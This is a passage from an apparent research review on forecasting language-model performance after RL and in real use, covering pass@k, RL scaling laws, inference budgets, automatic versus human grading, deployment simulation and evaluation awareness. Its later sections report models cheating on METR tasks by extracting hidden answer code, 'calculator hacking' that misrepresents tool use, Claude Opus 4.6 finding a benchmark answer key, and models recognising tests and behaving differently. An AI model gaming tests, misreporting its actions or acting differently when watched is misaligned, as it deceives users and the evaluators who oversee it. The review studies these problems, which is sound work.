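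|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | not applicable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | not applicable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss cannot rank models trained on different sets of examples, because each set has its own validation text. The same problem arises when comparing base models pretrained on different data.

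Ranking the candidates this way requires no RL runs, but predicting their final scores requires some. Kang and colleagues ran RL on all the models, fitted a line to a random half, and used it to predict the scores of the rest. When the candidates differed in their examples, pass@64 explained 92% of the variation in final scores for Llama and 98% for Mistral, compared with 58% and 73% for pass@1. The results were less consistent when the candidates differed in the number of examples and epochs. For Mistral, pass@64 explained 57% of the variation and the held-out loss explained 79%, with standard errors of around 30 points.

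The final score in these tests is the best result across several checkpoints from each of at least four RL runs per candidate. A developer who does only one run per candidate will get a noisier outcome, so the correlations would probably be somewhat weaker in that case. Kang and colleagues left Qwen3 out of the quantitative tests because its final scores were so close together. Their results cover only mathematics and GRPO, and they compare different fine-tuned versions of the same starting model.

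### RL from early checkpoints

A developer would prefer to know a base model's potential before fine-tuning it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of them mathematics. From each checkpoint saved during training, they ran RL directly, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL.

RL worked surprisingly early in pretraining. After 4 billion tokens, a fifth of the optimal amount for a model this size under Hoffmann's law, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone matched SFT followed by RL. On the harder MATH problems, RL was less effective than SFT.

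Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, on both benchmarks. Bansal and colleagues suggest using pass@k before RL as a low-compute check on whether RL will work. But between 4 and 10 billion tokens, RL failed to improve the model with some random seeds, and the reported scores exclude those runs. The scores therefore measure only how much a successful run gains. A developer also needs to know the chance of failure, as with the abilities that appeared in only some of Zhao's runs.

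The team also compared two ways of improving a 1-billion-parameter base model for MATH, either enlarging it to 4 billion parameters or adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning. The larger model scored higher than the original both before and after RL, but it gained no more from RL. The model trained on the extra data gained much more from RL, although its whole pretraining run took only about 30% as much compute as the larger model's. A developer who assumed that RL adds the same number of points to every base model would have missed this advantage.

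The order of the stages also matters. RL applied directly to a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. After SFT on the same questions, RL still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. RL barely changed scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics, but SFT reduced them by an average of 4 to 8 points, a loss that a forecast of the mathematics score would not show.

### When the base model never succeeds

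A pass@k of zero might mean that the model cannot solve the problem, or that it would need more attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) studied this with simple operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, wrapping around after nine. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. The test problems are chains of two to four operations that include both F and G.

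Qu trained versions of three small language models, some only on F and others on F and G separately. She then trained some of each on 100 or 300 examples of chains. Before RL, she measured pass@64 on 150 new problems, and she then ran the same RL procedure on every version. Each cell below gives pass@64 before RL, then pass@1 after RL, averaged over three seeds.

| Practice before RL | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
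|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 chains | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 chains | 0.033 → 0.172 | 0.020 → 0.234 | 0.093 → 0.399 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.476 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 chains | 0.180 → 0.452 | 0.633 → 0.979 | 0.073 → 0.311 |
| F and G, then 300 chains | 0.893 → 0.988 | 0.987 → 0.989 | 0.533 → 0.868 |

All nine versions with a pass@64 above zero improved, and eight of the nine at zero did not. Among the nine above zero, pass@64 ranked 35 of the 36 pairs in the same order as their final scores. But pass@1 calculated from the same 64 samples ranked 34 pairs correctly, so the large number of samples may have mattered more than the choice of measure. Several of the versions that improved would probably have scored zero on a test with one attempt per problem.

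Tests of the separate skills poorly predicted which versions would improve with RL. The versions trained on F and G carried out each operation almost perfectly, yet two of the three learned nothing from RL. The versions trained on F and 300 chains failed almost every isolated test of G but still improved, because they could use G within a chain.

The exception was Gemma, which had practised F and G but solved no test problem in 64 attempts. Qu checked the training logs afterwards and found that, before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If the test problems were equally hard, Gemma would solve none in a set of 150 about 64% of the time, so its zero was unsurprising. RL therefore had a few successes to build on. A developer who wants to know whether RL can start should measure pass@k on the RL training problems, using many more than 150 of them.

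RL can also raise a model's single-attempt accuracy above its pass@64 before RL. Qwen2.5 with F, G and 100 chains solved 7% of the problems within 64 attempts before RL, and 31% in a single attempt afterwards. These are toy tasks, so the results show that such gains are possible, but not how common they are in mathematics or programming.

### From pretraining loss to RL reward

Shen and colleagues tried to predict the result of RL from pretraining itself. In their chess experiments, the models learned from human games, then from written-out lines of play, and finally from RL on puzzles. The reward was 1 only if the model found every move of the solution. From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, with models of 20 to 680 million parameters, the team fitted a joint law:

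R = f(L) + g(N, D) × (log₁₀ C_RL − 20)

R is the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt, L is the pretraining loss, and C_RL is the RL compute in FLOP. The term f(L) is the expected score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, and it rises exponentially as the loss falls. The gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute is g(N, D), which depends on the number of parameters N and, more strongly, on the number of pretraining tokens D. At a fixed model size, ten times as many tokens raised this gain by about 1.6 to 1.9 points.

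Pretraining loss predicted the score better after more RL. The strength of the rank correlation rose from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL to 0.99 at 10²⁰. This is consistent with Kang's finding that pre-RL scores can mislead, because the factors that made Kang's scores misleading did not vary in the chess experiments. Every model went through the same SFT, and all the pretraining data came from one source.

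To test the law, the team left out every model of one size, refitted the formulas and predicted that size's results.

| Size left out | Typical error in the score |
|---|---|
| 20 million | 1.3 points |
| 50 million | 1.6 points |
| 200 million | 1.7 points |
| 680 million | 4.8 points |

Only the last row requires extrapolation to a larger model, and its error is almost three times as large, even though 680 million parameters is only 3.4 times the next size down. Shen and colleagues treat 4.8 points as the minimum error for models beyond 680 million. They also trained models at two new sizes, 32 and 410 million, for which the typical error was 2.3 points and the law underestimated the larger model.

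Much of the error comes from forecasting the loss. When the team left out one run at a time, the typical error was 1.9 points with a forecast loss and 1.0 with the measured loss. The law also predicts a run's average score better than it predicts how much the score improves during the run. In the typical run, a flat line at the average score fitted better than the forecast based on a predicted loss. The team points out that some runs barely improved, so even small errors make the forecast look bad in this comparison. Still, a developer deciding how much RL to run needs to predict the improvement as well as the average.

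To check the pattern outside chess, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mostly mathematical text and ran SFT and RL from 14 checkpoints taken between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Again, checkpoints with lower loss scored higher after RL, and those trained on more tokens improved faster. The experiment used only one model size and only mathematics, so it tests the pattern but not the extrapolation to larger models.

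However, longer pretraining does not always help. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer and colleagues (2025) compared two checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model. After instruction tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to the parameters becoming more sensitive as pretraining continues, so that fine-tuning does more damage to what the model has already learned.

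The two results may be compatible. Springer's checkpoints were trained on more than ten times as many tokens as the longest run in Shen's mathematics experiment, at about the same model size, and were then instruction-tuned without RL. Still, neither a curve fitted to shorter runs nor the pretraining loss would reveal such a decline. Companies that train small models well past the loss-minimizing split should fine-tune a few late checkpoints before extending a run.

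### Tasks without a checkable answer

All the RL results so far come from mathematics, chess or string puzzles, where a program can check the answer. Requests for medical advice or creative writing have no single right answer, and a base model may not respond to them at all. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) therefore tests whether a base model can recognize a good response instead of asking it to write one.

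The RuDE method uses pairs of responses to the same request. A language model writes one response that meets every item on a list of criteria, then a second of similar length that fails to meet one to five of them. Another language model checks both. Human reviewers agreed with the labels on 92% of a sample of 100. The base model is given two worked examples and must identify the better response in each pair. Its score is the share of pairs it gets right. The full set has 28,683 pairs covering medicine, law and finance, complex instructions, and creative writing.

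Li and colleagues tested 16 base models with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The base models' scores correlated above 0.90 with the performance of their instruction-tuned versions on the corresponding benchmarks. But scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests such as MMLU correlated only weakly with performance on medical requests after tuning. The study is useful because it includes some very large models and tasks that the other studies leave out.

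However, the correlation covers a wide range of model sizes. A measure that separates a 4-billion-parameter model from a 1-trillion-parameter one may not separate the similar base models that a developer usually has to choose between. The weakest models also did worse than random guessing. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41% on the easiest pairs, where guessing would give 50%, so trouble with the answer format may have lowered some scores.

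The team ran its own RL on only three models, using medical requests. RuDE correctly predicted that Qwen2.5-14B would do best, followed by Qwen3-4B and then Qwen2.5-7B. It is encouraging that RuDE ranked the 4B model above the larger 7B one, but a random ranking of three models would be right one time in six.

### How far an RL run extrapolates

Once developers have chosen a starting model, they have to decide how much RL to run. Khatri and colleagues describe the score during RL with an S-shaped curve:

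R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^γ)

R₀ is the score before RL, A is the ceiling that the score approaches with unlimited compute, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and γ sets the steepness of the curve. The ceiling on the score is the counterpart of the floor on the loss in a pretraining law. Two RL methods can therefore differ in how quickly they improve a model, in the ceiling they approach, or in both.

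Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in their experiments. They found that some design choices mainly change the efficiency of RL while others change the ceiling, and they combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. To test the law, they fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and extrapolated to 100,000. The later scores followed the predicted curve closely.

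This is good evidence that a developer can predict the second half of a stable run from the first. But the extrapolation is much shorter than the hundredfold or thousandfold ones common in pretraining, and the test used held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. A developer who has to set the RL budget beforehand has only short runs to extrapolate from, and these may provide very little information about the performance ceiling.

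Two hypothetical curves illustrate the problem. Both start at a score of 0.20. One has a ceiling of 0.60, with C_mid = 10 and γ = 1. The other has a ceiling of 0.80, with C_mid = 18.8 and γ = 0.934.

| RL compute (arbitrary units) | Ceiling of 0.60 | Ceiling of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| 2 | 0.267 | 0.266 |
| 4 | 0.314 | 0.314 |
| 100 | 0.564 | 0.696 |
| 1,000 | 0.596 | 0.786 |

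The curves differ by at most about 0.001 up to 4 units, far less than the noise in any realistic benchmark, but by 13 points at 100 units. A developer who stopped the pilot run at 4 units could not tell whether the large budget was justified.

Shen and colleagues ran into this difficulty in chess. Only the runs of their 20-million-parameter models came close enough to levelling off for them to fit the full curve. Across ten such runs, the estimated ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, and a linear function of pretraining loss explained 90% of the variation. Fitting the full curve for the larger models would have taken about ten times as much RL compute per run, so they used the straight-line law above instead. They warn that this law holds only before the score starts to level off.

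These results suggest that a developer could save compute by running RL to saturation on small models and using the pretraining loss to predict the ceiling for a larger one. So far the evidence is ten runs in chess, all at one model size, so it doesn't show how the ceiling changes with size.

### RL compute and inference compute

A developer can also raise scores by letting the model reason for longer. When OpenAI released o1, it published charts of accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, against RL compute and inference compute. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while the same increase in inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. The RL trend is roughly half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take about 10,000 times the compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this pattern, with accuracy rising from about 26%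 to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

If this pattern holds, multiplying RL compute by ten gives about the same improvement as letting the model reason three times as long. The early RL gains still required little extra compute, because RL started from such a small share of the total. A tenfold increase in RL compute raises total training compute by only 9% if RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if RL already uses as much as pretraining. On this pessimistic view, RL scaling slows sharply once developers reach that point, and further progress depends more on inference compute, which is needed for every answer.

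The difference in recurring costs is also the best reply, since RL is paid for once and longer answers cost more on every query. Suppose a company spends X on RL and Y on answering users over the model's lifetime. Ten times as much RL costs an extra 9X. Getting the same improvement by making answers three times as long costs an extra 2Y. So more RL is cheaper if Y is more than 4.5 times X, which may well be true for a widely used model.

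The comparison also overstates how much inference contributes. Much of the improvement from base models to reasoning models came from longer chains of thought, but RL trained the models to use them productively. A model without that training might gain little from more inference time.

It is also risky to assume that other RL runs will have the same slope as OpenAI's charts. The charts come from one company and one kind of mathematics test, and OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes. Khatri's experiments show that changing the RL method can alter both compute efficiency and the performance ceiling. In Shen's chess models, RL improved the score faster when the model had seen more pretraining data. A developer with a new base model would have to measure the slope again.

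## Test conditions and performance in real use

Inference compute is one of several conditions that can differ between an evaluation and ordinary use. A benchmark has clearly worded tasks, a fixed compute budget and usually an automatic grader, while a user may ask a vague question, spend more or less compute on it, and judge the answer by standards that no program checks. The last step in predicting a model's performance in real use from a small training run is to estimate how much these differences matter.

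### Constant and changing gaps

The gap is the test score minus performance in use, with both on the same scale. Its effect on a trend depends on how it changes with training compute:

slope in use = slope on the test − slope of the gap

Test scores and performance in real use follow the same trend if the gap between them stays constant as compute grows. If the gap changes with scale, the test trend is a biased estimate of the trend in use. Suppose test scores are higher than performance in use and rise by 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, while the gap widens by 4 points. Performance in use then rises by only 6 points.

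| Training compute (FLOP) | Test score | In use, constant gap of 15 | In use, widening gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| 10²³ | 50 | 35 | 31 |
| 10²⁴ | 60 | 45 | 37 |
| 10²⁵ | 70 | 55 | 43 |

A developer who measured the gap only at 10²² FLOP and subtracted 15 points from every later forecast would overestimate performance at 10²⁵ by 12 points.

Even a constant gap between test and real-use performance matters when the developer needs to know an absolute level, but one good measurement can correct for it. If two training recipes have the same gap at the target size, their test scores still rank them correctly. Finding out whether a gap changes is harder because it requires precise measurements at two or more scales. If the gaps measured at two scales have independent standard errors of 2 points each, the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so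 a true widening of 4 points would be hard to distinguish from no change.

A test can also understate how well a model performs in real use, for example when the test allows too little inference compute.

### Scores at several inference budgets

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and other methods that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. One simple method is to let the model work longer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested its effect on three generations of models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

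The study used five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added earlier AISI results on two cybersecurity tests. On the five main benchmarks, each model could use 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limits. When the model's context filled up, it summarized its earlier work and continued. It could also submit up to 999 answers. In one of the two conditions, the model was told whether each answer was correct.

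Scores on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert questions) and TerminalBench (tasks in a computer terminal) kept rising as budgets grew well beyond the usual size. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A small fixed budget can therefore understate the capabilities of newer models more than those of older ones.

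A simple formula shows what this does to a trend. Let C be training compute relative to a small model, and T the token budget in millions. Suppose the score is

S = 30 + 5 log₁₀C + 5 log₁₀T + 7 (log₁₀C)(log₁₀T)

The gain from a tenfold increase in training compute is then 5 + 7 log₁₀T, so it depends on the budget.

| Token budget | Small model | Model with 10 times the training compute | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
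| 1 million | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| 10 million | 35 | 47 | 12 |
| 100 million | 40 | 59 | 19 |

All three gains are correct, but each applies only at its own budget. Without the last term in the formula, the gain would be 5 points at every budget, and a test at a low budget would give the right slope.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the token budget in a test can change the measured trend. It estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. At the current frontier, this length rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated, at the smaller budget and over a somewhat longer period, that the length doubles every 4.7 months. A slope 60% steeper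 would shorten the doubling time to about 2.9 months.

The token budget affects the slope because longer tasks need more tokens. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed rose with human working time to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A cap cuts off the longest tasks first, so it has very little effect on the measured performance of a weak model that solves only short tasks, but lowers a strong model's much more. Models completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours only when they had at least 30 million tokens.

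These comparisons use released models, which differ in more than training compute. They show that the budget can change the trend across generations, but they do not measure how large the effect would be among models trained with the same recipe at different scales. The main benchmarks also had at most 100 tasks each, and FrontierMath had only 12, so one problem changes its score by more than 8 percentage points.

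A high score with feedback can overstate performance in use, because few users can immediately tell a model whether its answer is right. McFadyen's team found that feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems. But the team used only simple, general methods, so a company that builds special tools for a task may get more out of the same model.

Larger token budgets don't improve performance on every task. AISI found that every model levelled off within its usual budget on HealthBench, a medical test. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, with no plateau, on a 32-step network attack and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own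 work, for example by running code.

Measuring the whole curve is expensive because steady gains require exponentially more tokens. In March 2026, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of points on its cybersecurity tasks. A low cap also keeps models comparable. AISI explains that without its 2.5-million-token limit, the latest models succeed so often on its narrow tasks that it cannot calculate a time horizon. But the cap understates what models can do, and harder tasks would be a better remedy.

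A developer planning a training run should fit the trend separately at several test-time compute budgets, because results at low budgets describe what most users will get and results at high budgets show what a well-funded user could achieve. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) adds that a report should state how the evaluators generated and combined the answers, when they stopped, and how uncertain the result is. It also cautions that if the tasks are too easy or uniformly too hard, the curve of performance against compute will look flat even if the model could do more with extra compute.

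Unequal elicitation can bias the slope too. If a team spends months building tools for its newest model but tests the older ones with a basic setup, the trend will look too steep. This is the same mistake as tuning a large training run more carefully than the small pilot runs.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June 2026. It found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

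METR (2026) treated these attempts in three different ways when calculating the model's 50% time horizon, which is the time humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

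The scoring rule alone makes the highest estimate at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four doublings. Discarding the attempts left no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. Evaluators who rely on the trend will be slow to notice when a new model departs from it.

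The rule for scoring cheating affects the slope of the measured trend because models cheat at different rates. Suppose an older model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly and cheats on 2, while a newer one solves 55 honestly and cheats on 20. The improvement is 5 points if cheating counts as failure, 23 if it counts as success, and about 18 if evaluators exclude the tasks each model cheated on from its score. If both models had cheated on the same 2 tasks, all three rules would show an improvement of about 5 points.

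Counting cheating as failure probably reflects real use best, since a user gains nothing from a program that passes its tests by copying the answers. But it may understate capability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without the shortcut. METR also suspects that prompts and task wording influence how often models cheat. A developer should keep both fixed across a scale ladder and report legitimate successes and cheating attempts separately.

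### Automatic grading and maintainers' judgement

Even when a model doesn't cheat, an automatic grader may accept work that a user would reject. In a separate study, METR (2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects. The benchmark's grader runs tests on the model's patch, which is its proposed change to the code. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 patches by five AI models without knowing who or what had written them.

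The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% approval scores 50%. After this adjustment, the automatic scores averaged 24.2 points higher than the maintainers' scores (standard error 2.7). About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge.

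It is much less clear whether the gap is widening. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points per year more slowly than the automatic ones, but the standard error is 5.5, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20. The estimate also depends on how METR analysed the data.

| Analysis | Widening of the gap, points per year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Without the adjustment for human patches | 15.5 | 4.6 |
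| Only models that led the field at release | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Sphinx project only | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| scikit-learn project only | −12.1 | 10.0 |

METR therefore treats the difference in trends as weak evidence. The adjustment matters because dividing by 0.68 makes the maintainers' trend 47% steeper. The horizontal axis also shows release date rather than training compute, so a developer could not use even a precise result to determine how the gap changes along a scale ladder.

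The share of patches that pass the tests and the share that maintainers would merge can change by different amounts from one model to the next. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, many patches went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code quality, so the share that maintainers would merge barely rose. The next step, to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, mainly improved code quality. Automatic grading would overstate the first improvement and understate the second.

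The models had a single attempt, while human developers can revise their work after a review. METR does not claim that the models lack the ability to satisfy maintainers, and it expects better elicitation to close part of the gap. Automatic graders can also reject correct work. OpenAI points out that the tests attached to real code changes can be too strict, because they were written to check one particular solution. METR found only one such case among 27 issues, but a benchmark with stricter tests could have a smaller or even negative gap.

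### Trials with working developers

A more direct way to measure performance in use is to let people do their ordinary work with and without AI. In a trial from February to June 2025, METR paid experienced open-source developers to work on tasks from their own projects and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

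METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten developers from the first trial, AI reduced task time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. Among the new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

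METR considers the new data unreliable because some developers and tasks were left out of the trial. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR believes the true speedup is probably larger. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have added to the problem. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to report their time.

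This selection effect will grow as AI tools improve and fewer people agree to work without them, so the trial will miss more of the benefit. The measured trend in usefulness could then be flatter than the true one, even though the trial uses real work. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments and fixed tasks, which would reduce the selection effect but make the work less realistic.

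*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which systems did well on benchmarks but disappointed in practice. One system for detecting sepsis missed 67% of cases despite strong internal validation. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring how much a person's own ability to reach a goal changes over time. Their examples show that large gaps between benchmark results and real use occur in several fields, but a collection of failures can't show how common such gaps are or whether they grow with scale.

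### Simulating a deployment

OpenAI has tried to make testing more like real use by replaying real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message. The unreleased candidate model then writes the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of undesired behaviour, and a grading model labels the known kinds. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast of how often that behaviour will occur after release. After release, the team applies the same graders to real traffic and compares the results with the forecast.

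The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of behaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lying to the user about the use of tools. The team fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, although it had improved the method after the model's release. It made the forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect.

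OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of how often a behaviour would occur were off by a median factor of 1.5. For a behaviour with a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

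Williams and colleagues also checked whether the simulation predicts if a behaviour will become more or less common from one model to the next. They mainly compared it with OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the existing test in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the existing test's six misses were ties, because no model produced any extremist content on its prompts. Excluding those ties, it was right in 7 of 10 cases.

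The simulated rate of harassment fell from 34.2 per 100,000 for GPT-5.1 to 29.2 for GPT-5.2, while the real rate fell from 70.4 to 56.0. Both simulated rates were about half the real ones, so the error largely cancelled when the two models were compared. The simulation failed in one of the 13 cases, which was sexual content for the same two models. It predicted a fall from 56.2 to 37.8, but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7.

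The advantage is less clear for forecasts of the rate itself. The next table shows in how many categories the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rate more accurately than each alternative did.

| Alternative | All categories | Rate changed by at least 1.5 times | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing test with difficult prompts | 6 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Assume the previous model's rate | 11 of 20 | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 |

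The team had predicted that the simulation would forecast better overall than the previous model's rate, but the data did not support this. Many behaviours hardly changed between the two models, so the old rate was a strong forecast. The simulation does better on the large changes that matter most for a release, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which behaviours will change, so the 92% is not the chance that a new forecast will be right.

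To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own real traffic. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference from its real rates had to come from the simulated environment. The simulation caused most of the largest errors, and without its effect the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users ask mattered less over these releases, although a product with new abilities could change user behaviour more.

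Tools are the hardest part of the environment to reproduce. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read files, change them or contact other systems. Letting an untested model make these calls on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore used another language model to imitate the tools' responses in a test on 120,000 of its employees' coding-agent sessions. The imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only network services.

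Another model, GPT-5.4, then tried to tell the real session from the simulated one. It mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, almost the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that the sessions look realistic to GPT-5.4, but it is less direct evidence that rates of rare behaviours will match.

Outside researchers do not have access to OpenAI's traffic, so the team repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Using the public data, the team could still predict which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, well above chance. For misaligned behaviour such as deceiving the user, the graders normally read the model's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. Withholding it raised the average error from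 a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

The method measures how often a model does something undesired in ordinary conversations. It does not measure capability, so it could miss a dangerous ability that no user in the sample asks for. OpenAI also does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, which need targeted sampling. The method requires a finished candidate model, so it can inform the decision to release that model but comes too late to guide the choice of its data, size or RL budget.

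Its design could still help with those choices. A developer could replay real tasks with several models of increasing size, grade whether each model succeeds, and compare the resulting trend with the one on a benchmark. OpenAI notes that the technique could apply to any property of a model in use, but the published results cover only undesired behaviour.

### Whether models recognise tests

Realistic conversations also reduce the risk that a model will recognise a test and behave differently. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that such behaviour has become more common, and that testing before release could therefore miss dangerous capabilities.

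When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For conventional tests, including SWE-bench and a mathematics competition, the figure was 99% to 100%. Models probably recognise tests less often during the task itself, when nobody asks them to. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs of such recognition on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and in under 1% of real conversations.

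A model that recognises a test can score higher or lower as a result. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that a web-research question came from a benchmark, found the answer key and used it, which would raise its score. A model that hid an ability during tests would score lower. For undesired behaviour, they give the example of a model that deceives people in 5% of test cases but 25% of real ones. It would pass a test with a 10% limit and exceed that limit in use.

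They define the evaluation differential as the average result under test-like conditions minus the average under conditions like real use, with the tasks held fixed. This is the gap described at the start of this section, limited to differences in context. They also prove that an average over both kinds of context cannot reveal it. For example, one model might always show a behaviour in tests and never in use, while another might show it half the time in both. If half the runs come from each context, both models average 50%, but the differential is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. More runs of the same benchmark do not help, so a developer has to measure the two contexts separately.

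Evidence conflicts on whether recognition of evaluations grows with model size, which is the important question for a scaling trend. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports a regular increase across 15 open models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found no such regularity within two model families.

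Manek used a linear probe to look for a direction in a model's internal activations that separates test prompts from prompts in real use. A score of 0.5 means the probe does no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. He also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test, a question that guessing would answer correctly 50% of the time.

| Model | Parameters | Probe score | Correct when asked |
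|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.79 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.75 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.59 | 51% |

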